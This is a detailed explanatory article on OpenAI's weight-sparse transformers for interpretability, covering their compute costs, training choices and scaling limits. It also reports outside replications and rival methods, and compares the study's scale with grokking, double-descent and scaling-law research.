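Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they can't easily skip the zeros in a sparse network, even though a network with one nonzero weight in a thousand should need only a thousandth of the multiplications.

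Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, has units called tensor cores that perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. To keep the tensor cores busy, the processor copies a rectangular tile of neighboring numbers, up to 128 × 256, from its main memory to a small, fast memory, then multiplies the whole tile at once.

A tile of weights that size has 32,768 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero ones are scattered at random, an average tile contains about 33 of them. Practically no tile is empty, so the processor can't skip any, and 99.9% of its multiplications are by zero.

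The paper doesn't break down the factor of 100 to 1,000, but a rough calculation gives a similar range. Suppose a sparse model is about as capable as a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights. If the processor multiplies all the zeros too, the sparse model needs more compute by a factor equal to its total number of weights divided by its number of nonzero weights. That factor is 109 for the model with a width of 2,048 and 3.7 million nonzero weights, and about 1,000 for the sparsest models. The assumption is crude, because a nonzero weight is unlikely to contribute equally to capability in both kinds of model.

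One workaround Gao and colleagues considered is to leave the tensor cores idle and use the chip's other units, which can handle individual weights. Those units are about 16 times slower, so this should be faster once fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, the researchers found it faster only below about one in 100, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

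Another option is a pattern that the tensor cores do support, in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. It can at most double the speed, and the researchers usually gained less than that.

A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never match a chip designed for dense ones. Any weight might have to travel to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring for those routes takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. They conclude that weight-sparse networks can't be as efficient as dense ones, so OpenAI will not be able to train a leading model this way.

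### What stays dense during training

Even a perfect method for skipping zeros would speed up training less than one might expect. Each weight matrix takes part in three large multiplications per training step, and they require about equal amounts of work:

| Calculation | What the processor multiplies | Can it skip the zeros? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | weights × activations | yes |
| Backward pass, effect of each activation on the loss | weights × gradients | yes |
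| Backward pass, effect of each weight on the loss | activations × gradients | no |

The last multiplication involves no weights, so sparse weights don't make it smaller. Even if the other two required no computation, training would still take a third of the original work, so it could be at most three times faster.

The training rule makes this step hard to avoid, because a weight that is currently zero may be among the largest after the next update. Only a small share of the calculated gradients matter, but the program can't identify them until it has compared all the weights. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this comparison or spreading it over many steps.

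The optimizer is also dense, because Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A model with 475 million weights therefore needs 950 million averages, no matter how few of its weights are nonzero. The researchers tried keeping only the most important averages, but the models always learned noticeably less well.

The gradual reduction in nonzero weights also increases the computation needed for training. If the share of nonzero weights falls evenly from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even software that skipped every zero could cut the work by no more than a factor of four. This obstacle may be easier to remove, since the researchers also tried reducing the share within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss.

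Choosing which values to keep also takes significant time, because the standard software sorts them. The team wrote a faster version that starts with an estimated cutoff, counts how many values exceed it, and adjusts the cutoff until the count is right.

### Choosing fast experiments over large models

The team chose to accept some of this inefficiency. Early in the project, the researchers experimented with changes to the training procedure that would have allowed faster sparse software. Many of these changes would have required organizing the code in a way that made new ideas slower to try, so they decided to "focus on research velocity". They think the remaining engineering problems can be solved but don't expect to train drastically larger models until someone solves them.

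The team used this flexibility to test many training settings. The appendix graphs 18 separate comparisons, including the size of attention heads and the length of the warmup, an initial period in which the training steps grow to full size. Some settings were essential. For example, training was unstable without a cap on the size of each update's gradient. Removing the usual information about word order, however, made little difference to the loss. The team also searched for the best step size in every experiment, which multiplied the number of runs.

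The individual runs were cheap by OpenAI's standards. If a model with 403 million possible weights goes once through the study's 35 billion tokens of training data, the usual rule gives

6 × 403 million × 35 billion ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

with every zero included. One H100 could do this in about a day at top speed, and in several days at more realistic speeds. GPT-3 took about 3,700 times as much compute.

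The 100- to 1,000-fold penalty explains why OpenAI can't make its leading models sparse, but not why the experiments stopped at a billion parameters. A company that trains models on 100,000 processors could easily have paid for a run ten times as large. It would have been harder to repeat such a run for every setting and width, then search for circuits in each model thousands of times.

### Simple code for small models

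The researchers also chose training data that might let a small model develop circuits worth studying. GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, two of OpenAI's large models, generated all of it. About 10 billion tokens are Python code with especially simple and repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python.

The idea came from *TinyStories*, a 2023 paper by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li about how small a language model can be and still produce coherent English. A small model trained on varied text has to spread its capacity over a huge number of patterns and may learn few of them well, but it can learn patterns thoroughly if they keep recurring. Gao and colleagues hoped their mixture would make interesting circuits visible at a smaller scale "without making the data too toy".

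The researchers didn't test whether the simple data in the training mixture made the circuits simpler. In principle, they could have trained one model on the mixture and another on the broader code alone, then compared their circuits. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the circuits' simplicity comes from sparse weights and how much from simple data. The comparison with dense models is less affected, as long as both kinds of model saw the same data. But the circuits' absolute sizes, such as nine edges for closing a quotation, might be larger in a model trained on ordinary code. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part of the mixture.

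These small models also depended on large ones for their training data. A university group could train a network of this size, but in 2025 it would have had to find or pay for 35 billion tokens of suitable code.

### The limit at tens of millions of connections

The remaining reason is that Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They still call this a challenge in their abstract in the 2026 ICML program.

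This is consistent with their finding that larger models are more capable and more interpretable, because that finding is for a fixed number of nonzero weights.

If that number rises, the width has to rise in proportion to keep the connections per neuron the same. Ten times as many nonzero weights therefore require ten times the width, which means 100 times as many possible weights. With eight layers and about 38 connections per neuron, the numbers are:

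| Nonzero weights | Width | Possible weights | Share that is nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 million | 2,048 | 403 million | 1 in 109 |
| 37 million | 20,480 | 40 billion | 1 in 1,088 |
| 370 million | 204,800 | 4 trillion | 1 in 10,900 |

Only the first row corresponds to a model in the study. The other rows assume that the number of connections per neuron is what matters, which is plausible but unproven. Adding layers would also slow the growth. Still, the table suggests why interpretability might become hard to preserve at tens of millions of nonzero weights. A network in the second row would have more than 40 times as many total weights as the largest one OpenAI trained for this work. On this view, interpretability is limited partly by the extra compute that sparse models need compared with dense ones, which increases as the sparse models grow.

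In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes, and Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this. Sparse autoencoders, which most earlier studies used, often have millions of units, while the sparse transformers are only thousands of channels wide. An eight-layer transformer one million channels wide would have about 96 trillion possible weights.

They also consider possible problems that widening the models would not fix. Networks might benefit from sharing a few nodes among several concepts, in which case training would keep producing some overlap. Weight sparsity might need to be combined with other constraints, such as using only a few experts at a time. Most pessimistically, capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a possibility that results on the study's 20 simple tasks can't rule out.

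### From small models to GPT-3

In a forum post announcing the paper, Gao and colleagues say they mainly hope to scale the method up until they can train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They think fully understanding such a model would greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition.

The paper calls these future models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. The comparison works only if large dense models and smaller sparse ones share circuit motifs, which are recurring arrangements of parts. Researchers could then learn the motifs in a readable model and look for them in a leading one.

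There is little evidence so far that sparse and dense models share motifs. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model's losses on individual tokens, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models. But some tokens, such as the name of a new variable, are hard to predict whatever circuits a model uses, so the losses could correlate even if the models' circuits differed.

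A weight-sparse model at GPT-3's level would also be expensive. At 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, it would take between 370,000 and 3.7 million days of H100 time at top speed. For comparison, Infobae's reported figures for GPT-6 Astra come to 9 to 12 million processor-days. OpenAI could probably afford the lower end of this range for a research project. But the estimate assumes that the penalty stays constant as models grow, and the calculation above suggests it would increase. Better training methods since 2020 would lower the cost.

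The paper's second proposal is to save compute by training a sparse model, with bridges to a leading dense model, only on text related to one important behavior, such as deception or refusing requests. This would explain only part of the dense model, but it might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI also hopes for more efficient ways to train interpretable models, and says its results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

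Gao has since described the plan in smaller steps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025, says researchers could build an interpretable GPT-1 by designing better measures of interpretability and then improving their scores on them. They would then study that model to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1 had about 100 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than GPT-3.

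The essay concedes that weight-sparse training can't itself scale to leading models. Gao argues that it is still useful because it imposes few assumptions about what researchers will find. Once they know which structures recur in small models, they can design methods that use those structures to reduce compute. Elsewhere, Gao has called the need to train new models a downside, but one worth accepting because the approach produces such clean circuits.

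One reader of the essay doubted that the final goal makes sense, arguing that people probably can't fully understand AI systems because the systems absorb more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. Another wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and understand those completely before moving to two layers.

### No larger model in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a larger sparse model since the paper came out, but it hasn't announced that it has dropped the plan either. HyperAI Super Neural's *How OpenAI’s Circuit Sparsity Makes Large Language Model Reasoning Transparent* describes the version OpenAI made public in December 2025. It has 0.4 billion parameters, of which 99.9% are zero, so well under a million are in use.

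OpenAI has shown interest in a very different approach. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 with the startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that ordinary networks are much more readable than most researchers believe.

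*I Can See Everything*, a review of that work from October 2026, quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job if the positive and negative sides of each neuron count as separate neurons. Cammarata also thinks size helps, because the neurons of larger models have narrower meanings that are easier to recognize.

If this is right, it weakens the case for using 100 times as much compute to get readable neurons. There is still a case for sparse connections, because a neuron with a clear meaning may be connected to thousands of others, and someone tracing a calculation has to work out which of those connections matter. According to the review, Cammarata's findings thrilled many people at OpenAI, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were more reserved.

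## Outside tests of the sparse circuits

In February 2026 Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows program, repeated OpenAI's experiments on a smaller scale and asked whether the circuits show what the models really do. Drori's post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms most of the main results but gives four reasons to distrust the pruning step.

### Repeating the study on stories

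Drori trained four transformers with two layers each on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories:

| Width | Share of weights that is nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

OpenAI's tasks all used Python code. Drori wrote three in plain English:

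- **Pronouns:** The model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. The prompts use ten names.
- **Two names:** In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the right answer is "her", which matches the first name.
- **Question marks:** The model has to end a sentence such as "why do you want that key" with a question mark or a period.

On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the models have different numbers of nonzero weights.

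Drori measured circuits by their nodes, whereas OpenAI mainly counted edges. An edge count can mislead because a model with fewer weights has fewer edges to count. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows this in image-recognition transformers that lost most of their weights after training. Their circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole models did. Each circuit used at least as large a share of its model's weights as before. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because these models were not sparse from the start of training.

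OpenAI's pruning method freezes a removed node at its average activation. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

### How pruning can mislead

Drori gave the pruning program a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". A language model has no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but someone who saw only the 30-node circuit might conclude that the model had learned the rule.

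The number of possible circuits may be part of the explanation. A two-layer model with standard proportions and a width of 1,024 has 8,192 MLP neurons, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 30 of them. In addition, the model already distinguishes male names from female ones, so pruning only has to find a path from that signal to the two words.

In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, pruning left out a step that the full model performs, which makes the circuit misleading about how one attention head works. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last token back to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to all tokens. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over all the tokens still carries the name's gender.

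Some nodes also had a different function after pruning. In a two-name circuit, one node is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male, and it directly lowers the score of "him". In the full model, the same node's value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have this function there. Another node separates questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one. Pruning can cause such changes because removing most of a network alters the inputs to the remaining nodes.

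Finally, a circuit can behave differently from the full model on new prompts. Drori pruned on two-name prompts in which one name was male and the other female. Two rules fit these prompts equally well, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Right answer | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
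| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | him | her |

The full model with a width of 3,072 gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must mostly follow rule 1. Drori pruned it 100 times, varying only the random choices, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender pairs, which means they followed rule 2. Some runs therefore produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways.

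Drori also found that a small circuit's answer can depend on a few nodes that barely mattered in the full model. Just before the output, the model rescales its residual stream to a standard size. Removing nodes shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. For the two-name task, they then generalized better in the model of width 3,072 but worse in the one of width 1,024, so fixing the scaling doesn't fully solve the problem.

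### What the warnings count against

All four warnings are about the pruning method, and Drori says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They still weaken the evidence for sparse training, because OpenAI found its smaller circuits by pruning. Drori suggests developing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

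That measure may be hard to find. Drori checked how many of a model's 20 or so most important nodes appeared in each circuit, and every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their normal range, so Drori wasn't convinced this was the right measure.

The warnings may also apply less to OpenAI's circuits, because OpenAI fixed removed nodes at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits in these tests too, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. That number counts against sparse training, since a readable model should not need 100 nodes for so simple a rule. The weaker result on question marks also counts against it.

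The comments on the post were mostly sympathetic. One commenter, possibly from the OpenAI team, was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite." The same commenter called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns changed after pruning "very crisp".

Another commenter had seen similar failures when working on methods that split a model's weights into simpler components. With enough nodes to remove, a program can find a set whose effects cancel in exactly the right way. The commenter suggested adding an adversary that acts after the pruning program has chosen which nodes to keep. The adversary chooses which of the other nodes to remove, trying to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky set of removals would fail this test. The adversary needs limits, or it could break a faithful circuit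 by exploiting random noise.

A third exchange was about earlier work Drori had cited, in which similar methods found parts of networks with random weights that did well on image tasks. The commenter said that someone who searched enough random pieces of metal could find a usable screw, but this wouldn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The commenter also thought the finding was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network contains small parts that train well on their own. Drori replied that those parts still need training, while the ones in the cited work didn't, and the commenter conceded the point.

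### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem by looking for short descriptions of single weights in complete models, without pruning. Their automated test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
2. Show a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, the text around those tokens. It writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the tokens have in common.
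3. Score each function by switching the weight back on only at the tokens that the function selects, and then only at all the others.
4. Test the best function on new text.

If the function is right, switching the weight on at the selected tokens should undo nearly all the damage, and switching it on elsewhere should undo almost none. The score is

score = min(share undone at selected tokens, 1 − share undone elsewhere)

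Suppose setting a weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight on only at the selected tokens reduces that increase to 0.0002, undoing a share of 0.8. Keeping it on only at the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0009, undoing a share of 0.1. The score is then 0.8, just above the required 0.75. The researchers rejected any function that selected more than half of all tokens, since it could score well on the first part without explaining anything.

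They tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. These are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the function | On one new sample | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
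| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because both were trained on the same stories. Stricter tests widened the gap between sparse and dense models, because descriptions of dense weights often fit only the text they were based on. Weights in the sparse models also tend to have larger individual effects, which makes them easier to describe, but the sparse models still did better when the comparison was limited to weights with effects of similar size.

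For one weight in OpenAI's quote-closing circuit, the result depended heavily on how many tokens the description could use. The weight makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. The best score was −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. It rose to 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens.

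The method can also show details that a neuron's overall activity does not. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights respond to these verbs, but others lower its activity at verbs such as "thought" or at commas and periods.

These results support sparse training and do not rely on pruned circuits, but they show only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to a calculation. Most successful descriptions are simple, such as a list of tokens or a condition on the neighboring word. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the four models ranked in the same order each time.

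### A sparse model as an answer key

Drori could show that some circuits were wrong, but nobody has a complete list of the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues built a model to provide part of such a list. Their model has sparse activations but dense weights, so it doesn't test OpenAI's circuits, although it is relevant to some of the same questions.

The model has five layers and a width of 256, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. To test whether its neurons are readable, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons reached 67%, so extra width explains only a small part of the improvement.

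They then used the known neurons to compare a sparse autoencoder, which analyzes only an MLP layer's output, with a transcoder, which is trained to produce that output from the layer's input. Ideally, each tool would recover the vectors that the real neurons add to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's closest vectors scored 0.71 on average and the autoencoder's scored 0.47. The autoencoder did worse even though the layer's output was the kind of sparse sum it is designed to decompose.

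Another experiment tested the idea of superposition by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron mainly combined about 150 of the sparse ones, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron mixed signals related to body parts, verbs and expressions of time. This supports OpenAI's reason for training sparse networks, at least in a tiny model of children's stories.

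The circuits in this model deserve more caution. In one example, 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat" as the continuation of a story about a hungry boy. But the researchers set all the other neurons to zero and searched for the best circuit for a single prompt, so Drori's warnings could apply here too.

### Compact circuits without sparse training

Sparse training takes so much compute that it would be hard to justify if dense models already had compact circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for compact circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, without training anything.

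Arora and colleagues tested whether the model chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier studies needed far more units, partly because they examined an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's effect, which treats the model as linear around a given input.

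These circuits have few neurons but many connections. Preserving just over 80% of the model's preference took about 100,000 connections, too many for a person to trace the calculation by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many neurons, too, for people to interpret easily. Their result therefore weakens the case for using sparse training to get readable neurons, but not for using it to get readable connections.

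Drori expects circuits of this type to be more faithful than pruned ones, because the method ranks neurons by their estimated effects and doesn't search directly for the set with the lowest loss. Arora and colleagues also changed some of the neurons to see whether the answers changed as expected. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the other groups also altered the answer, with one exception.

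Yan and colleagues, whose method splits each matrix of a trained model into two sparse ones, compared it directly with sparse training. For comparison with their split version of GPT-2 Small, they trained a sparse model from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights:

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the matrices | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
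| Splitting, then adjusting the nonzero values | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.88 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

Splitting and adjusting matched the loss of sparse training with about 140 times fewer tokens, although this count excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two methods' circuits were about equally compact. On the other two, freezing the sparse model's circuits hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so its performance did not depend on the selected units.

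Yan and colleagues did not test OpenAI's method at its best, because about 32% of the weights in their sparse model were nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models. They also found that splitting a matrix into two dense ones that reproduce it exactly gave circuits with more edges. This supports OpenAI's view that sparse connections are what make circuits compact, even if sparse training isn't the only way to get them.

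Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrained existing models so that one chosen behavior depends on fewer connections. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behavior, and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced model reproduces the original model's outputs.
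3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behavior falls by no more than 5 percentage points and a measure of general language ability worsens by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviors in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using one graphics processor per run. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the best one a standard search found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the adapter, the same procedure gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

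The edge counts are not comparable with OpenAI's because an edge here connects whole attention heads or MLP layers and can contain thousands of weights. GPT-2 Small has only 2,041 possible edges. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges in 19 circuits that were small enough to check this way, and found that 11 of them had no unnecessary edges.

The retrained circuits describe a modified model that stays fairly close to the original. They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and for two of the behaviors they usually predicted its mistakes better than an equally large circuit taken from the original model itself. On ordinary text that the procedure hadn't used, the modified models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict words, was typically 9% higher than the original's. The tests used activation patching, which is more lenient than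 mean ablation.

Condensing one behavior left the other three as hard to locate as before. Researchers therefore have to choose each behavior in advance and retrain the model for it, whereas OpenAI hopes to make a whole model readable at once.

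## The three choices of scale compared

All three studies used networks far smaller than GPT-3, but they differed widely in scale. By the estimates below, training one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers took about 14,000 times as much compute as the longest grokking run. That ratio is larger than the one between GPT-3 and the sparse transformer.

### The compute for one run

The million-step grokking run took about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, ten times as much as a standard grokking run of 100,000 steps.

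A ResNet18 needs a different count because it uses each weight at many positions in the picture. In an early layer of the standard network, filters of 3 × 3 pixels connect 64 channels to 64 others at each of 32 × 32 positions, which takes

3 × 3 × 64 × 64 × 32 × 32 ≈ 38 million multiplications

Later layers have more filters but cover fewer positions. The two changes cancel, so most of the 16 main layers take the same number of multiplications. Three of them take half as many because they read from fewer channels. With the remaining small parts, the total is about 560 million per image, and training takes about six operations for each multiplication, as in a transformer. Nakkiran and colleagues trained on 50,000 images for 4,000 epochs, which gives

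6 × 560 million × 50,000 × 4,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

Training a sparse transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048 takes an estimated 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, counting the zero weights. This estimate is the least certain of the three because compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, which Gao and colleagues don't report for each run. They give only the size of the dataset, 35 billion tokens, and the estimate assumes one pass through all of it.

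| Run | FLOPs | Time on one H100 at top speed | GPT-3 took this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking, million steps | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 seconds | 52 million |
| Double descent, ResNet18 of standard width | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 11 minutes | 470,000 |
| Sparse transformer | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 day | 3,700 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 years | 1 |

The times are only a yardstick, since real runs take longer.

The order by size also depends on whether one counts all weights or only the nonzero ones. The sparse transformer has about 403 million weights in total, and the ResNet18 has about 11 million. But if only 3.7 million of the transformer's weights are nonzero, it has fewer nonzero weights than the ResNet18.

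### The compute for a whole study

Single runs understate the cost of the double descent study, which depended on comparing many networks. The compute for a ResNet18 grows roughly as the square of its width. If the researchers trained every width from 1 to 64, one sweep took as much compute as

(1² + 2² + … + 64²) / 64² ≈ 22

runs at the standard width. The paper's opening graph averages five trials, which makes about 110 such runs, or 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. This one graph therefore took nearly as much compute as training a sparse transformer.

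The paper's summary table lists ResNet sweeps at five levels of label noise on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. A single trial of each, plus the four extra trials for the opening graph, comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training GPT-3 still took about 1,800 times as much compute.

The grokking experiments take little compute, even with all the repeats. Power and colleagues tried twelve operations, with three runs at each training fraction. If we guess that they used 20 fractions per operation, that makes 720 runs of 100,000 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than training one ResNet18 of standard width. To measure how the delay depends on the amount of data, they used seven runs per fraction and up to 500,000 steps. At 20 fractions, these extra runs would roughly double the total.

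In the sparse study, looking for circuits may have taken more compute than training the models. Each pruning step processes 64 pairs of prompts, each prompt up to 256 tokens long, or at most 32,768 tokens. The weights stay fixed during pruning, so the program can skip one of the three large multiplications and needs about four operations per weight instead of six:

4 × 403 million × 32,768 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per step

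Each model had 5,120 pruning runs. If every prompt had the maximum length, about 300 steps per run would be enough for these runs together to use as much compute as training the model. With shorter prompts, it would take more steps. OpenAI's guide to the code also lists a set of searches with 768 runs per model and task instead of 256.

### What more compute would have changed

The double descent study investigated the effect of model size itself, while the grokking study used small models for convenience and the sparse study used them partly out of necessity.

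The double descent team could have swept more kinds of networks, but did not have the compute to repeat the study on ImageNet. By Belkin's rule of thumb, a network at the threshold for ImageNet needs about 2,000 times as many parameters as one for CIFAR-10. ImageNet also has about 20 times as many images, so one epoch would take about 40,000 times as much compute, even if the images were no larger.

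The grokking team could have repeated all its experiments with a network a hundred times larger. By the rough count above, this would have taken about as much compute as training one sparse transformer. It would have shown whether the delay depends on network size, but the team didn't need a larger network to study the effect.

The sparse-transformer team is the only one that clearly wanted larger models. It hopes to reach the level of GPT-3, but even a hundred times as much compute would not be enough if sparse training stays as inefficient as it is now. Engineering time was also a limit, since the team chose code that was easy to change over faster code.

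### What the favorable conditions cost

Each team also chose conditions that made its effect easy to see:

| Study | Favorable conditions | Result in less favorable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent | wrong labels, training to completion | a plateau for most networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, but still a peak on CIFAR-100 and in translation |
| Grokking | exact rules, little data, no weight decay in the best-known run | a shorter delay, or none, with more data |
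| Sparse circuits | simple code, choices between two options, circuits picked for their simplicity | circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges |

Exaggerating an effect does little harm if a weaker version appears without the exaggeration. Wrong labels exaggerate the peak in error as networks grow, but that peak also occurs on some datasets with correct labels. The peak during training appeared only in networks trained on some wrong labels, so there is no similar evidence that it occurs without them.

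Grokking is an intermediate case. The delay before generalization required a fairly small training set, but not the extreme settings of the million-step run. The finding therefore applies to learning an exact rule from barely enough examples, not to every network that has memorized its data.

For the sparse circuits, nobody can yet measure the cost, because the researchers didn't train comparable models on ordinary code alone.

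How much the use of small models matters depends on a study's purpose. The double descent study needed only realistic exceptions to general beliefs. Grokking has a stronger requirement as a test case for theories of generalization, since it has to share its mechanism with other networks, and it does so only in part. The sparse study has the strongest requirement, because it can help people understand leading models only if those models contain similar circuits.

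### Small models used for prediction

OpenAI has also used small models for a different purpose, to predict how larger models would perform. For their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The smallest was 512 times smaller than the grokking network, but because the study was about predicting the performance of larger models, people don't usually think of it as a small-model study.

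Their formula for a model with plenty of data is

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. It gives a loss of 4.02 at 1 million parameters and 2.83 at 100 million, so a hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.70. Repeating that step gives 1.99 at 10 billion parameters, a size beyond any model in the study. A company can use such a forecast to decide whether a very expensive model is worth training.

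Extrapolation works only if performance changes smoothly, which it does not in double descent or grokking. Someone who fitted a smooth curve to the narrowest networks in the double descent study would predict steadily falling error and miss the peak. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest, but in the million-step grokking run, validation accuracy at step 10,000 was almost no help in predicting accuracy at step 1,000,000.

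The results are consistent with each other because the networks were trained under different conditions. Kaplan and colleagues saw no overfitting in the models they trained on their full dataset, except possibly in the very largest. They also concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. A company that followed this advice would rarely train a model long enough to see double descent or grokking. The advice also explains why small models could be good guides to GPT-3 but not to what happens when a network fits its training data completely.

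### A study of GPT-4 by the same lead researcher

A year before the sparse study, Leo Gao led a project on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's largest models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries on the model's activations. For each token, the autoencoder kept only the entries with the largest values, set the rest to zero and tried to rebuild the original activations from what was left.

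The team trained this autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, close to the 35 billion in the sparse study's dataset. Because GPT-4 already existed, the team could study a leading model without training one. They only had to record GPT-4's activations at one point, five sixths of the way through the network.

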